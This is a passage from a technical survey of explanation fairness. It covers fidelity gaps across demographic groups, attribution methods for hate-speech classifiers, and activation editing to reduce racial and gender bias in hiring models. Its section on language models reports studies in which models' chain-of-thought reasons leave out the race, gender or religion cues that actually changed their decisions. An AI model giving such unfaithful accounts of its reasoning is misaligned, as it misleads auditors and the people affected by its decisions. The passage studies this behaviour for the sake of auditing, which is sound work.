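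The range of a feature's weight across models can support conclusions that its average cannot. In the linear example with a correlation of 0.9, the weight on house prices runs from about 0.7 to 1.3 among models whose error is within 0.018 of the best, so all of them rely on the proxy. With a correlation of 0.99, the range is 0.05 to 1.95, so the lender could adopt a model that hardly uses house prices with almost no loss of accuracy. The instability is useful to the auditor here because it shows that the lender does not need the proxy.

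Finding the range is harder for more complex models. According to *Allocation Multiplicity*, researchers can list every good model in some simple families, such as small decision trees and scorecards, but can only search or sample among neural networks. A search that finds no good model without the proxy is therefore weaker evidence that none exists than a complete list would be. But finding one such model is enough to show that the lender has an alternative.

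## Explanations that are less accurate for some groups

An explanation method can be accurate for most people but inaccurate for one group. In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) imagine doctors using a model that wrongly relies on inputs such as a patient's postcode. The explanations reveal this for male patients, so the doctors ignore the model and use their own judgement. For female patients, the explanations wrongly show that the model relied on fever and heart rate, so the doctors trust it. The women get worse care as a result, even if the model is equally unreliable for both sexes.

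### Two measures of the fidelity gap

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, studied this problem through fidelity, both for local methods such as LIME and for simple models that imitate the complex one across the whole dataset. In the simplest version, the fidelity $F_g$ for group $g$ is the share of its members for whom the explanation model and the real model make the same decision, and $F$ is the share for everyone. The maximum fidelity gap from the average is

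$$\Delta = \max_g\,(F - F_g)$$

The mean fidelity gap between groups averages the differences over all pairs of the $G$ groups:

$$\Delta^{\text{group}} = \frac{2}{G(G-1)}\sum_{g<h}|F_g - F_h|$$

Suppose fidelity is 97% for men and 93% for women, and the groups are the same size. The average is 95%, so fidelity for women is 2 points below the average and 4 points below fidelity for men. With two groups, the worse-served group's gap from the average equals the gap between the groups multiplied by the better-served group's share of the data. The gap from the average is therefore small compared with the gap between the groups when the worse-served group is the majority.

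### How a close imitation can halve a fairness gap

An auditor who sees only the explanation model might use it to estimate the real model's fairness gap. Balagopalan and colleagues proved how far off that estimate would be. Let $B(x)$ be the real model's output for person $x$, let $E(x)$ be the explanation model's output, and let $\varepsilon(x)$ be the error, so that

$$E(x) = B(x) + \varepsilon(x)$$

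Average both sides over group 1, do the same for group 2, and subtract:

$$\bar E_1 - \bar E_2 = (\bar B_1 - \bar B_2) + (\bar\varepsilon_1 - \bar\varepsilon_2)$$

The left side is the explanation model's demographic parity gap, and the first bracket is the real model's. The two gaps differ by the difference in mean error between the groups. The same proof works for equal opportunity if the averages cover only people who would repay.

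In a hypothetical group of 100 men and 100 women, the real model approves 60 men and 40 women, a gap of 20 percentage points. The explanation model refuses 3 of those 60 men and approves 7 more women, for totals of 57 and 47. It agrees with the real model on 190 of 200 people, or 95%, but its gap is only 10 points. Its mean error is −0.03 for men and +0.07 for women, and the difference of −0.10 accounts for the 10 points missing from the gap.

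Fidelity counts wrong approvals and wrong refusals alike, although they change the approval rate in opposite directions. If the explanation model instead refused 5 of the 60 approved men and approved 5 extra women, its fidelity would be 95% for both sexes, so the fidelity gap would be zero. But its approval rates would be 55% for men and 45% for women, which halves the parity gap. Conversely, if it made no errors for men and wrongly approved 5 women and wrongly refused 5 others, its fidelity would be 10 points lower for women, but the parity gap would be exactly right.

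High average fidelity is even weaker evidence of accuracy for a group when that group is small. If women were 10% of applicants, an explanation model could agree with the real model on 95% of cases and still disagree with it on half of the women. If all those errors were in the same direction, its estimate of the parity gap would be off by 50 points.

Explanations that are less accurate for some groups cause problems when a lender discloses only a simplified scorecard, or when people judge the model by its explanations. An auditor who can query the real model is unaffected, because they can calculate its parity gap directly.

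### Four datasets and four explanation methods

Balagopalan and colleagues measured fidelity gaps on four datasets: the Adult census data, records of 20,427 law students used to predict who passes the bar exam, records of 21,139 intensive care patients used to predict deaths, and records of 6,150 defendants used to predict reoffending. They compared five racial groups of law students, two racial groups of defendants, and men and women in the other two datasets. For each dataset they trained a logistic regression and a neural network, leaving the protected attribute out of both. They explained both models with LIME, SHAP and two global imitations: a small decision tree and a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature.

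These are the results for the neural networks, in percentage points and averaged over five repetitions:

| Dataset | LIME: worst group below average | LIME: mean gap between groups | LIME: gap in mean error | Decision tree: mean gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 6.9 | 20.6 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| Law students | 21.4 | 12.2 | 3.8 | 7.4 |
| Intensive care | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Defendants | 0.9 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 2.3 |

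The paper's summary reports gaps of up to 7% between groups, and fidelity up to 21% below average for disadvantaged groups. The 21% is LIME's result for law students. The 7% seems to come from LIME's AUC results. AUC here measures how well the explanation model separates the cases the real model approves from those it refuses. The gap in agreement on the Adult dataset was almost three times the 7% figure.

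Despite that gap of 20.6 points, mean error differed by only 0.8. LIME's average predicted probability was nearly right for each sex, but LIME disagreed with the network's decisions much more often for one sex. Someone reading individual explanations might have noticed a problem that would hardly show in the difference in average predictions.

On the Adult dataset, explanations were less accurate for men than for women. About a third of the people in the dataset are women, and a third of the 20.6 gap between the two groups is 6.9, which matches the reported gap from the average. If the explanations had been less accurate for women, the gap from the average would have been about 14. Popoola and Sheppard warn of "double jeopardy", in which the groups most exposed to biased predictions also get the least reliable explanations. That can happen, but Balagopalan and colleagues found that the minority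 group does not always get the worst explanations, so an auditor has to measure which group is worse off.

LIME's gaps were much smaller for logistic regression, at most 2.4 points, probably because a straight line approximates a nearly linear model well. SHAP's gaps were zero for every dataset when explanations included all the features. The efficiency property guarantees this, but it doesn't guarantee that SHAP divides each score correctly among the features. When the researchers kept only some of the features, as people usually do to make explanations readable, the gaps grew for both SHAP and LIME.

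### Attempts to repair the gap

Balagopalan and colleagues first tried to repair LIME with Just Train Twice, a method that fits the explanation model, finds the cases the model gets wrong, and refits it with more weight on those cases. With neural networks, this reduced the AUC gaps on three datasets but not on the one about defendants. Only the improvement on Adult was statistically significant, at a lenient 10% level. Gaps of 1 to 2 points remained.

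For decision trees, they balanced the data by repeating cases from the smaller groups until every group was the same size. This mostly failed to help, and it made the gap much larger for the logistic regression on intensive care data. Balancing is meant for cases where the smaller group has the worse explanations. On Adult, the decision tree's explanations were also worse for men, so repeating the women's records gave more weight to the group that already had better explanations.

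Changing the explanation method could make a larger difference. Replacing LIME with a decision tree on the Adult network lowered the gap in agreement from 20.6 points to 3.4, although the tree describes the model as a whole rather than its behavior around each person.

The researchers also tried making the model fairer. When they reduced the network's parity gap for law students from 14 points to 9, the decision tree's gap in agreement fell from 7.4 to 0.8, but the gap measured by AUC rose from 5.8 to 7.0. When they reduced the parity gap to about 1 point, the network predicted that more than 99% of students would pass. An explanation that always predicted a pass would match that network almost perfectly for every group, so a small fidelity gap may just mean that the network's predictions barely vary.

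### Where unequal fidelity comes from

In these experiments, the least fair models tended to have the largest fidelity gaps. Part of the reason may be arithmetic. An explanation model that predicts a low income for everyone agrees with the real model whenever the real model predicts a low income. The difference in fidelity between men and women therefore equals the real model's parity gap, which is 16 points for the Adult network. LIME did better than this overall, but any explanation that errs towards the common prediction will look more accurate for the group that usually gets it.

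Another suspected cause is that the other inputs carry information about group membership. In all four datasets, Balagopalan and colleagues could predict the protected attribute from the remaining features much better than chance. For intensive care patients, they then kept only ten features, none of which carried information about sex on its own. The gaps in agreement for the global explanations fell to between 0 and 0.6 points, but AUC gaps of up to 6.6 points remained for decision trees. The model now predicted death for only about 3% of patients, which makes the AUC very sensitive to a few cases. The same experiment on law students produced models that gave everyone the same prediction.

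Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, tested possible causes one at a time on simulated data, using LIME to explain logistic regressions and neural networks. These are the largest gaps they found between groups:

| Problem in the data | Largest fidelity gap |
|---|---|
| Concept shift: a feature affects the outcome differently in each group | 27.6% |
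| Covariate shift: the training data miss part of one group's range | 4.5% |
| One group has few training cases | 1.6% |
| The model lacks a relevant feature | 1.6% |

A group's small share of the training data did little harm by itself. In a neural network that did not receive the protected attribute, the gap was 0.19% whether the disadvantaged group made up 5% or 50% of the data. Group size mattered mainly when the network received the protected attribute, because it could then learn a separate rule for the small group from few examples.

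A simple case shows why concept shift is worse. Suppose each extra hour of work raises a score by 1 point in group 1 and lowers it by 1 point in group 2. Group 1 makes up 90% of the data, and both groups work similar hours. A single line fitted to everyone has a slope of $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8$, which is roughly right for group 1 but has the wrong sign for group 2. If hours had the same effect in both groups, the line would fit both, however small group 2 was.

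The ranking in the table partly reflects how severe the researchers made each problem. In their strongest concept shift, the feature raised the chance of a positive outcome in one group and lowered it three times as steeply in the other. Few real datasets would show such a large difference. The researchers also tested the Adult dataset, where weekly hours relate to income differently for men and women, and again found that concept shift and omitted features contributed to unequal fidelity.

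In the simulations, removing the protected attribute from the model narrowed the gaps in explanation accuracy between groups when the attribute had no direct effect on the outcome, but widened them when it did. A developer who removes sex from a model may therefore make its explanations less accurate for one sex if sex directly affects the outcome.

### Other measures of explanation quality

Dai and colleagues compared groups on stability, consistency between repeated runs and sparsity, which depends on how many features receive a sizeable attribution, as well as on fidelity. They used six attribution methods to explain logistic regressions and small neural networks on German Credit, COMPAS and a dataset of student grades. Of 162 comparisons between groups, 30 (18.5%) showed a statistically significant difference. The share was 33% for Integrated Gradients, 30% for SHAP, 11% for LIME and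 4% for MAPLE, a method related to LIME.

Each test compared only five averages per group, one from each run, so a result was significant only when the two sets of averages hardly overlapped. But chance alone would still produce about 5 significant results in 162 tests. The larger number found suggests real differences, though the tests are not independent, because they share datasets and models.

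Dai and colleagues could not check explanations of neural networks against known weights, so they kept each person's five highest-ranked features fixed, added small random changes to the rest, and measured how much the predicted probability changed. A large change suggests that the explanation missed something important, but it may also mean that the person is close to the decision threshold. Suppose the random changes add 0.4 to the log-odds, the scale on which logistic regression adds up its features. A probability of 0.50 then rises by 0.10, but a probability of 0.95 rises by less than 0.02. If women's predictions cluster around 0.50 and men's around 0.95, women's explanations will look worse even if the method describes both equally well.

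Dai and colleagues treat any difference in fidelity between groups as a fault of the explanation method, but their test seems too sensitive to the model's confidence to support that. They are more cautious about differences in sparsity, because if a model really uses more inputs for one group, an accurate explanation for that group should be longer, and forcing the lengths to match would make it less accurate.

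### Gender and language models

In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) found differences far more often in language models. They applied six attribution methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, to five models: BERT, TinyBERT, FairBERTa, RoBERTa and GPT-2. The largest has 355 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They used seven metrics to measure how well each explanation identified the words the model relied on, how complex the explanation was, and how much it changed when the input changed slightly.

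Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) built two of the four datasets for *GECOBench* by rewriting 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of classic books in male, female and non-binary versions. One dataset changes every gendered word, and the other changes only those that refer to the sentence's subject. Dhaini and colleagues used the male and female versions, and the models had to identify the gender. The third dataset contained pairs of sentences, such as "As a woman CFO, she cut budgets ruthlessly" and the same sentence about a man, and the models had to identify which one expressed a stereotype. The fourth was COMPAS, rewritten as text.

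In total there were 5,040 combinations of dataset, model, explanation method, metric and random seed. Male and female inputs differed significantly in 3,647 of them (72.4%). In 2,761 (54.8%), the difference was also what the paper calls considerable, meaning an effect size of at least 0.2 on Cohen's $d$:

$$d = \frac{\bar x_M - \bar x_F}{\sqrt{(\sigma_M^2+\sigma_F^2)/2}}$$

Here $\bar x_M$ and $\bar x_F$ are the average scores for male and female inputs, and $\sigma_M^2$ and $\sigma_F^2$ are the variances.

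On the GECO sentences, the model has to predict gender, so comparing male and female sentences also means comparing the model's two answers. Differences were most common there. For example, the measure of sensitivity to small changes differed considerably in 85% of runs on GECO, compared with 42% on the stereotype sentences and 45% on COMPAS. On COMPAS, RoBERTa had a true positive rate of 0 and a true negative rate of 1, so it probably gave everyone the same prediction. That may be why it had relatively few differences on that dataset, although the paper suggests that larger models may help.

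### Training from scratch

The models had learned from large collections of text that contain gender stereotypes, which could explain the results. To rule this out, Dhaini and colleagues gave BERT and GPT-2 random starting weights and trained them only on the GECO sentences, which are identical apart from the gendered words. More than 80% of the runs still showed significant differences. The researchers conclude that explanation methods can contribute to the differences, along with datasets and models.

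The control shows that the differences can arise without biased pre-training text. It does not isolate the effect of the explanation method, because a model trained on perfectly balanced data can still treat the two genders differently. Suppose a model predicts "female" whenever a sentence contains "she" or "her" and "male" otherwise, and is always right. Removing "she" from a female sentence changes the prediction, while removing "he" from a male sentence does not. A metric that removes the highest-ranked words and measures the drop in confidence would therefore give female sentences much better scores, even if every explanation were perfect.

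The published results are what one would expect if the models usually treat "male" as the default answer, although Dhaini and colleagues did not test for this. Masking words tended to reduce the model's confidence more for female sentences, both in the models trained from scratch and in the others. This happened whether the test mainly masked words with high attributions or words with low ones. Dhaini and colleagues also observe that the direction of the difference was often the same for all the explanation methods applied to a model, so the direction seems to depend more on the model than on the method.

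Retraining a model can also change which gender gets the better explanations. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 with five different seeds on the GECO sentences that change every gendered word, and explained it with plain gradients, five of the seven metrics differed significantly between male and female sentences in every run. But the average effect sizes for those five metrics ranged from −0.52 to 0.58, with standard deviations between 1.08 and 3.28. Such small averages and wide spreads could only occur if the explanations were better for male sentences in some runs and for female sentences in others. The explanation method was the same each time, so differences between the retrained models must have caused the reversals. A cleaner test of the method would use a model built to treat both genders by the same known rule.

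Wilming and colleagues changed the model and checked its explanations against known answers. Only the gendered words in GECO carry information about the label, so the researchers scored each explanation by the share of its attribution that fell on those words. They retrained different parts of BERT and found that updating the embeddings, the layer that turns words into numbers, improved the scores most. A small model trained from scratch scored even higher with almost all the explanation methods. They conclude that gender bias from pre-training affects the explanations.

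Their benchmark compares ways of training, not explanations of male and female sentences, so it adds little to the evidence for a gap between genders. A low score is also ambiguous. If an explanation highlights "kitchen", the method may have made an error, or BERT may really associate kitchens with women and the explanation has correctly exposed that bias.

### Which differences matter

A statistically significant difference may be too small to matter. Each GECO test set in the study by Dhaini and colleagues had about 322 sentences of each gender, enough to make a typical effect of 0.15 significant. Even at their threshold of 0.2, conventionally considered a small effect, a random sentence from the higher-scoring gender scores higher than a random one from the other only about 56% of the time. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) found that all eight measures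 of how language models justify decisions differed between demographic groups with p-values below $10^{-62}$, yet the effects ranged from small to large.

Small groups create the opposite problem, because noise can look like a large gap. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert, 2026) compares explanations of a hate speech classifier for posts about eight groups, measuring the gap in explanation quality between the best-served and worst-served groups. If explanations were equally good for all eight groups and each group's average had a standard error of 0.02, the expected gap would still be about 0.06. An auditor who uses this measure should first calculate how large a gap to expect by chance.

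Talukdar and colleagues reduced their gap by training the classifier to hide information about the group and to focus on the words that human annotators had marked as hateful. The resulting model was more accurate than ordinary BERT, although stronger pressure to hide the group lowered its accuracy somewhat. They measured how well the explanations matched the annotators' choices, which may differ from what the model uses. If a classifier relied on the name of a religion, an explanation that accurately showed this would still score badly.

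Whether a gap appears can also depend on the faithfulness metric. On the stereotype sentences, metrics that delete words showed significant differences in 71.5% of runs, while metrics that only partly mask words showed them in fewer than 20%. In half of the settings where Dai and colleagues found any significant difference, it appeared on only one metric.

The metric should depend on how the explanation is used. For someone estimating a parity gap from an explanation model, the right metric is the difference in mean error. It is already in percentage points of approval, so it needs no threshold for a "considerable" effect. For a lender that sends reasons to refused applicants, the useful metric is the share of people in each group who receive a wrong reason. If that share is 8% for men and 11% for women, and the lender refuses 5,000 women a year, 150 more women receive a wrong reason each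 year than would at the men's rate.

There is less evidence about how much these gaps affect decisions. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated an admissions officer who sees predictions of which students will pass the bar exam, along with explanations of varying fidelity. Larger fidelity gaps led to larger differences in how often the officer decided correctly about men and women, and the researchers estimated that more than 200 of about 60,000 applicants a year could receive a wrong decision. But they assumed that worse explanations lead to worse decisions, and took the size of that effect from experiments on a different task.

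## Explaining bias in language models

A language model, unlike a random forest, can write out reasons for its decisions. An employer that uses one to screen job applicants can read those reasons, calculate attributions for the words in the prompt, or study the model's activations, which are the numbers its network computes as it processes text. Researchers have used all three methods to look for bias. The written reasons are the easiest to obtain but have so far been the least reliable.

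### Written reasons that omit race and gender

Developers often have a model write a chain of thought, step-by-step reasoning that leads to its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman showed that this reasoning can omit what changed the answer. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), they added text to prompts to suggest a particular answer. The models' answers shifted, but their reasoning did not mention the added text.

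Models' explanations can also omit the influence of demographic cues. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares how much each concept in a question affects a model's answer with how often the model's explanations mention it. The questions came from BBQ, a dataset designed to expose social stereotypes. On one question, the explanations always mentioned people's behaviour and never their identity, although identity had a relatively large effect on GPT-3.5's answers. On another, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had opposite gender biases, and neither model's explanations mentioned gender.

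Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, looked for hiring decisions in which a model's reasoning left out the influence of race or gender. They gave models the same résumés with different names and pronouns. In one scenario, Claude 4 Sonnet, which had been trained to reason before answering, chose to interview Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often than white and male ones. Changing the demographic signal flipped the decision on 63 résumés, but the model's reasoning never acknowledged race or gender in these cases. With 63 independent cases, the true rate of acknowledgement could still be as high as 5%, but is unlikely to be much higher.

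### A search for unmentioned biases

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for biases that a model doesn't mention. A language model reads a few applications and proposes factors that might affect decisions, such as gender, religion or a formal tone. For each factor, a program writes two versions of every application, one that promotes the factor and one that removes or reverses it. The researchers then take the pairs that received different decisions and use McNemar's test to check whether significantly more of them favour one version. They call a factor an unmentioned bias if the difference is significant and the tested model cites the factor in no more than 30% of those pairs.

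One study tested seven models on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. In hiring, five models had unmentioned biases in favour of women, and five in favour of people with names or affiliations associated with Black Americans. Most of these effects were between 3 and 5 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, but mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. For one applicant, it described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version of the application and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

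Omitting religion may be accurate in some of those cases, because a model can give different answers to the same application by chance. A 3.7-point effect on 2,500 loans is a net change of about 92 decisions, which might consist of 162 changes in favour of the minority religion and 70 against. If the 70 are random, about 70 of the 162 probably are too, and religion did not cause those changes. But that would still leave 92 changes caused by religion, or 40% of the 232, well above the 12.4% in which the model mentioned religion.

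Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic shift in decisions, whether or not it is unfair. For example, they also found shifts in favour of proficient English, which a lender might be able to justify. They warn that the direction of an effect may depend on the applications tested. The hiring task used a single job description, for software engineering, so the preference for women might not extend to nursing.

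The rate of mentions varied greatly between models. GPT-4.1 mentioned one concept related to race in 6% of its ordinary responses, and Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned it in 67.5%. In drug-safety decisions, *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025) likewise found that ChatGPT-4o referred to patients' social characteristics more often than a small medical model, which did so less than 15% of the time in most categories. Some mentions deny that the characteristic affected the decision. On loan applications, Grok called demographic details "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting", which Arcuschin and colleagues count as a mention. Training a model to reason doesn't seem to reduce the number of unmentioned biases. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, had as many on the loan task as a related model without that training.

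### When an omission is reasonable

A short explanation can't list everything that affected a decision. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint. This defence works best for small influences, such as those in *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026), an audit of how models choose between physicians. The physician's gender accounted for 3.0% of the total importance of the factors tested, and ethnicity for 3.5%. Of the 21,143 reasons the models gave, gender and ethnicity were each mentioned in at most 0.03%, or about six. The physician's rating was mentioned in 57% to 91%, depending on the model.

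An answer about ratings may be enough for a patient who asks why the model chose a particular doctor. But the models recommended Black women 3.9 percentage points more often than white men, and an auditor who read all 21,143 reasons would have found no sign of this gap. Reasons that leave out demographics are also harder to defend for the 63 résumés, where the demographic signal seems to have decided the outcome.

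A model may also react to a name without classifying the person by race, in which case its reasoning would contain no judgement about race to report. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) asked models to infer a user's race. GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99.3% of the time when the prompt stated their race, but only 8.6% to 35.6% of the time from names. Tests that swap names may therefore understate how differently a model would treat people if the prompt stated their race.

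The reasons a model gives can differ by gender even when none of them mentions gender, and an auditor can find the difference by comparing many of them. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), four of five models used a smaller share of competence adjectives for the female versions of matched senior-level résumés. The results for race were inconsistent. Of 130 comparisons of words about agency and warmth, 48 were significant, compared with the six or seven expected by chance, but 27 matched stereotypes and 21 went against them.

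### Attributions to words in hate speech detection

Word attributions do not rely on a model's explanation of its own predictions. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* tests whether they can detect biased predictions by hate speech classifiers, identify the fairest of several models, and help train a fairer one. The researchers tested BERT, RoBERTa and three generative models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, on online comments that refer to race, gender or religion.

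To measure bias in a prediction, they replaced the words for one group with words for another, such as "black" with "white". The individual unfairness of a comment $x$ is the resulting change in the probability of the model's original answer:

$$IU(x) = \left|\,f(x) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{g'} f\bigl(x^{(g')}\bigr)\right|$$

Here $x^{(g')}$ is the comment rewritten to refer to group $g'$, and $K$ is the number of other groups. An attribution method detects bias well if the comments with large changes are also those where it gives a large attribution to the group words. These are the correlations between the two for race:

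| Attribution method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the word, ignoring the direction of the effect | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Deleting the word, keeping the direction | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention (how much weight the network gives the word) | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Gradient, combined by size | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gradient, averaged | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |

The two gradient rows differ only in how they combine each word's attributions into one score. A network represents a word as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and each number gets its own attribution. One row averages these attributions, so +3 and −3 cancel to give 0. The other takes the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives about 4.2.

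The researchers conclude that the better methods detect biased predictions effectively. That seems right for BERT but overstated for Qwen3-4B, where even a correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation. Still, the attributions identified bias much better than the model's own answers did. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B whether bias had influenced its predictions, it answered yes for only 86 of 4,000, and those had an average unfairness of 0.07 points, compared with 2.59 for the rest. The half of the predictions with the largest gradient attributions averaged 5.02 points, and the other half 0.09.

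Two standard tests of faithfulness, which mask highly ranked words and measure the effect on the prediction, did not show which methods would detect bias. The DecompX method did best on both tests for BERT, but its correlation with unfairness was only 0.40. The tests assess the attributions to every word, while detecting bias depends only on the attributions to words that refer to groups.

Deleting a group word is very similar to swapping it for another, which probably explains part of the deletion method's success. An auditor with a list of group words can make the swaps directly and measure the change. The deletion method took about four seconds per comment on Qwen3-4B, while a swap needs only one or two extra runs of the model.

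Measuring unfairness directly also worked better than using attributions to choose a model. The researchers ranked seven versions of each BERT-type classifier, and four ways of prompting each generative model, by their average attribution to group words. No attribution method consistently predicted the unfairness ranking on new comments as well as measuring unfairness on a separate sample of 200 to 500 comments. For the generative models, direct measurement predicted the ranking perfectly, although with only four candidates a random ranking would be right one time in 24. The researchers suggest that methods for reducing bias also change how attributions behave, so a model with lower attributions than another may not be less biased.

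Attributions were more useful in training. The researchers added the attributions of group words to the quantity that the model minimises, as in the penalties for tabular models described earlier. With Integrated Gradients and BERT, the racial gap in the share of hateful comments missed fell from 8.9 percentage points to 2.1, while accuracy fell from 79.0% to 78.0%. But when the researchers tuned the penalty to reduce the gaps in accuracy and in false positive rates instead, those gaps widened. Across methods and datasets, the gap in missed comments narrowed most consistently.

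Such a penalty might hide a model's bias from attribution methods without removing it. To check this, the researchers tried to detect biased predictions in the retrained models. Deleting words detected them about as well as before, but attention did much worse, especially when the penalty had also used attention. An auditor should therefore use a different method from the one used in training.

The study left out models that reason before they answer, because their attributions pointed mostly to the reasoning rather than the comment. This is a serious limitation for hiring, where an attribution might lead an auditor back to the written reasons that omit race. Dhaini and colleagues found that attributions for language models can also be less accurate for one gender.

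### Realistic context in hiring

The remaining approach is to examine the model's activations. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) studies how models represent a user's expertise and concludes that behavioural tests underestimate the demographic associations inside the models. An association that doesn't affect a model's answers harms nobody, but it may start to affect them when the prompt changes.

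Karvonen and Marks found that adding company details to a prompt can widen racial gaps in interview rates. In simple tests, four different instructions against discrimination kept these gaps to about 2 percentage points or less. When they added Meta's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page, Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2 points to 11 in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no.

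The gap disappeared in those three models when they were asked to reason before answering. But racial gaps appeared again when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. For that test, the researchers used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a study of 18 models, also found that asking for a rationale does not reliably reduce bias. Meta's statements about diversity did not explain the gap either, since it remained about the same size when Karvonen and Marks deleted them. All these models are more than a year old, and the gaps in newer ones may differ.

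### Editing race and gender directions

Instead of adding more instructions, Karvonen and Marks edited the activations of four models whose internals are public. They first ran each model on artificial scenarios, such as credit decisions, that signalled a person's race or gender. At each layer of the network, they averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other. After rescaling, this gives a direction $u$ of length 1 that separates the groups. They then shifted every activation $v$ to

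$$v' = v - \bigl(\langle v,u\rangle - b\bigr)\,u$$

where $\langle v,u\rangle$ is the position of $v$ along the direction and $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If inputs about white people average 4 and inputs about Black people average −2, the midpoint is 1, and the edit moves every activation to 1 along that line. It changes nothing at right angles to the line.

The edit reduced the gaps to under 1 percentage point in most tests and under 2.5 in all of them. The researchers also tested résumés without names, where the only clue to race was membership of an alumni group from either a historically Black college, such as Morehouse, or a mostly white one, such as Emory. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges, and the edit mostly removed this preference, even though the directions came from unrelated scenarios. This is better evidence that the models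 used race than a high attribution would be, because changing the suspected cause changed the decisions.

The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 0.10 percentage points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.48 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.11 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.71 for Gemma-3 12B. It changed the overall acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points where the models had shown no bias. A simpler edit, which set the position along the direction to zero, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

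MMLU does not measure whether the edited models still choose good candidates, and the prompts typically had no detailed job description to judge them by. The edit also requires access to the model's activations, which employers usually lack when they rent a model that runs on another company's servers. Some internal edits work less well. Karvonen and Marks cite Nguyen and Tan (2025), who used another method to remove racial information from two smaller models. This roughly halved the bias but did not transfer well between prompts.

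### Sparse autoencoders and random seeds

Subtracting averages works only for a concept that someone has already thought to test. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that splits activations into many features without being told what to look for:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $h$ is an activation, $z$ is a much longer list of feature strengths, $\sigma$ is a function that sets most of them to zero, and $\hat h$ approximates $h$ using the few that remain. Each feature has its own direction in $W_{\text{dec}}$. Researchers infer what a feature represents from the text that activates it, such as adverbs of frequency. An auditor could look for features that respond to women's names and switch them off.

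The features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns depend heavily on its random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their seeds. They matched each feature to a partner in the other SAE and counted it as shared if the two had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. Only 42% of features were shared for Pythia 160M, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, where each SAE had about 131,000 features. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Many of these had clear meanings, so they were not simply noise. An older type of SAE, which limits the total strength of the features instead of keeping a fixed number of them, was more stable.

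Newer work suggests that unstable features, which rarely reappear in other SAEs, matter less to the model. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and checked how often each feature reappeared. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, and about 10% of features almost never did. Features were much more stable than in Paulo and Belrose's results, perhaps because the models and SAEs differed. Removing the unstable features had little effect on GPT-2's next-word predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as of the stable ones. Even after training on 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), about 8% of features were still unstable.

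The unstable features also occupied much the same region of activation space in every SAE. Two SAEs can have no matching features and still cover the same region, just as any position on a map can be given by its distances north and east or by its distances north-east and north-west.

### When the instability affects decisions

Paulo and Belrose's result does not directly undermine Karvonen and Marks's hiring edits, which did not use SAEs. Karvonen and Marks found each direction by subtracting one average from another. This involves no random starting point, so the same model and scenarios give the same direction each time.

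When an edit does use SAE features, the effect of the seed depends on how many features the auditor removes. Suppose gender lies exactly along the north–south line on the map. In the first SAE, removing the north feature removes gender completely. In the second, removing only the north-east feature leaves about 71% of the gender signal, because the north-west feature still carries it. Removing both features eliminates gender in either SAE, but also erases whatever the east–west line represented.

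*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest evidence on whether different features can serve the same purpose, although it varied the amount of training data instead of the seed. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2 2B, only 2.2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens closely matched those learned from 500 million. Yet the two SAEs reconstructed the activations almost equally well, and they performed similarly in a test of whether removing the features for one class affects other classes. Results varied more in a test of stopping a classifier from relying on a misleading correlation, but they did not steadily improve with data. They varied most in tests of removing a whole area of knowledge from the model.

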